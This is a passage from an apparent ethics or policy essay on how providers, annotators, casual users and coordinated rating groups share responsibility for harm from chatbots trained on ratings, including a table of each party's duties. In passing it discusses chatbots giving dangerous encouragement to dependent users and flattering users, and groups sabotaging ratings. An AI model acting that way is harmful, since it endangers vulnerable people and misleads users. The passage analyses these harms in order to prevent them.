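An average can hide serious harm. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are with users who are unusually dependent on it, and it gives them dangerous encouragement in 10% of those conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with these users, of which about two would be dangerous. The company might dismiss those two as chance. If it tested 1,000 conversations with such users, it would find about 100 dangerous ones.

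A provider can run such tests and, at least for a popular chatbot, afford them. Getting the necessary knowledge is harder, because finding dependent users in real data may require the company to guess at people's mental health. It could reduce this intrusion by working with volunteers and simulated users, though it would still miss groups that nobody had thought of. It is fair to require a deployer that serves an unusual population, such as a charity for people with eating disorders, to tell the provider what to test, but not to pay for all the testing.

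### Heavier duties for organised and professional contributors

Some contributors can do more to prevent harm than a casual user can. If a hospital's doctors supply most of the ratings for a medical chatbot, they have substantial influence over it and the expertise to use that influence well. The hospital can require them to check an answer before approving it, as long as it gives them time to do so. A professional association could publish standards for such ratings.

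A company can also expect more care from annotators than from users, because rating is their job, provided that it treats them fairly.

The main question about coordinated groups is whether they should have to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure would help a provider find sabotage, but it would also let the provider discard the ratings of critics trying to make a chatbot less flattering. A ban on fake accounts and on rewarding dangerous answers would target sabotage more directly and leave honest campaigns alone. Organisers should bear more of the duty than ordinary members, just as they should bear more of the blame.

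### The tests applied to four parties

| Party | Power | Knowledge | Fair burden | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Very little over other people's answers | Whether she liked an answer, but seldom what her rating does | A few seconds | Rate honestly if at all, and report a serious fault if she notices one |
| Paid annotator | Some over the examples she judges, little over the instructions | The instructions, but often not their purpose | Whatever she can do without risking her livelihood | Judge carefully, and object to plainly harmful instructions when it is safe |
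| Coordinated group | Sometimes a great deal, especially on unusual subjects | Its own aim, and a rough idea of its effect | More for organisers than for members | Avoid harming others, and stop if the campaign does |
| Provider | Control over rewards, tests and releases | Combined ratings and conversations | Substantial, since it profits and can spread the cost | Keep records, inform users, test for harm and withhold unsafe versions |

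A person can move between rows. A casual user who is a pharmacist can tell better than most people when a chatbot gets a dose wrong, so she has a stronger reason to report it. If she organises 200 colleagues to rate answers about medicines, she also gains power and should take more care that their ratings are right.

### Where the main views agree

The main views start from different ideas of responsibility, but they mostly agree about these four parties. None gives a good reason to blame a casual user for a chatbot's flattery. Maitra and colleagues object to blaming her because companies design the products. Matthias would say that she lacks control, and Floridi would let her show that she could not have prevented the result. Young and Buddeberg would ask her to act without calling her guilty.

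These views are also all compatible with strong duties for the provider. Matthias doubts that makers can control everything a learning machine does, but they don't need complete control to keep records, run tests or withhold a release. Goetze would add a duty to apologize and repair the harm if it occurs despite these precautions. Floridi and Young both leave room for ordinary blame when a group sets out to make a chatbot dangerous, and people can defend contributors' rights without defending sabotage.

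The remaining disagreement is mostly about politics. Mühlhoff wants ordinary users to help bring about regulation, which is a much larger task than reporting a fault. The test of burden supports a modest version of this duty for people who have the time and an organisation to join, but it does not justify criticising everyone else for not taking part.

Maitra and colleagues fear that talk of users' duties will draw attention away from companies. The Raine case points to a more direct danger, that a company will cite a user's breach of duty to reduce what it owes. Lawmakers could guard against this by keeping users' duties separate from companies' liability. For example, they could encourage people to report faults while providing that a failure to report never reduces a victim's compensation.
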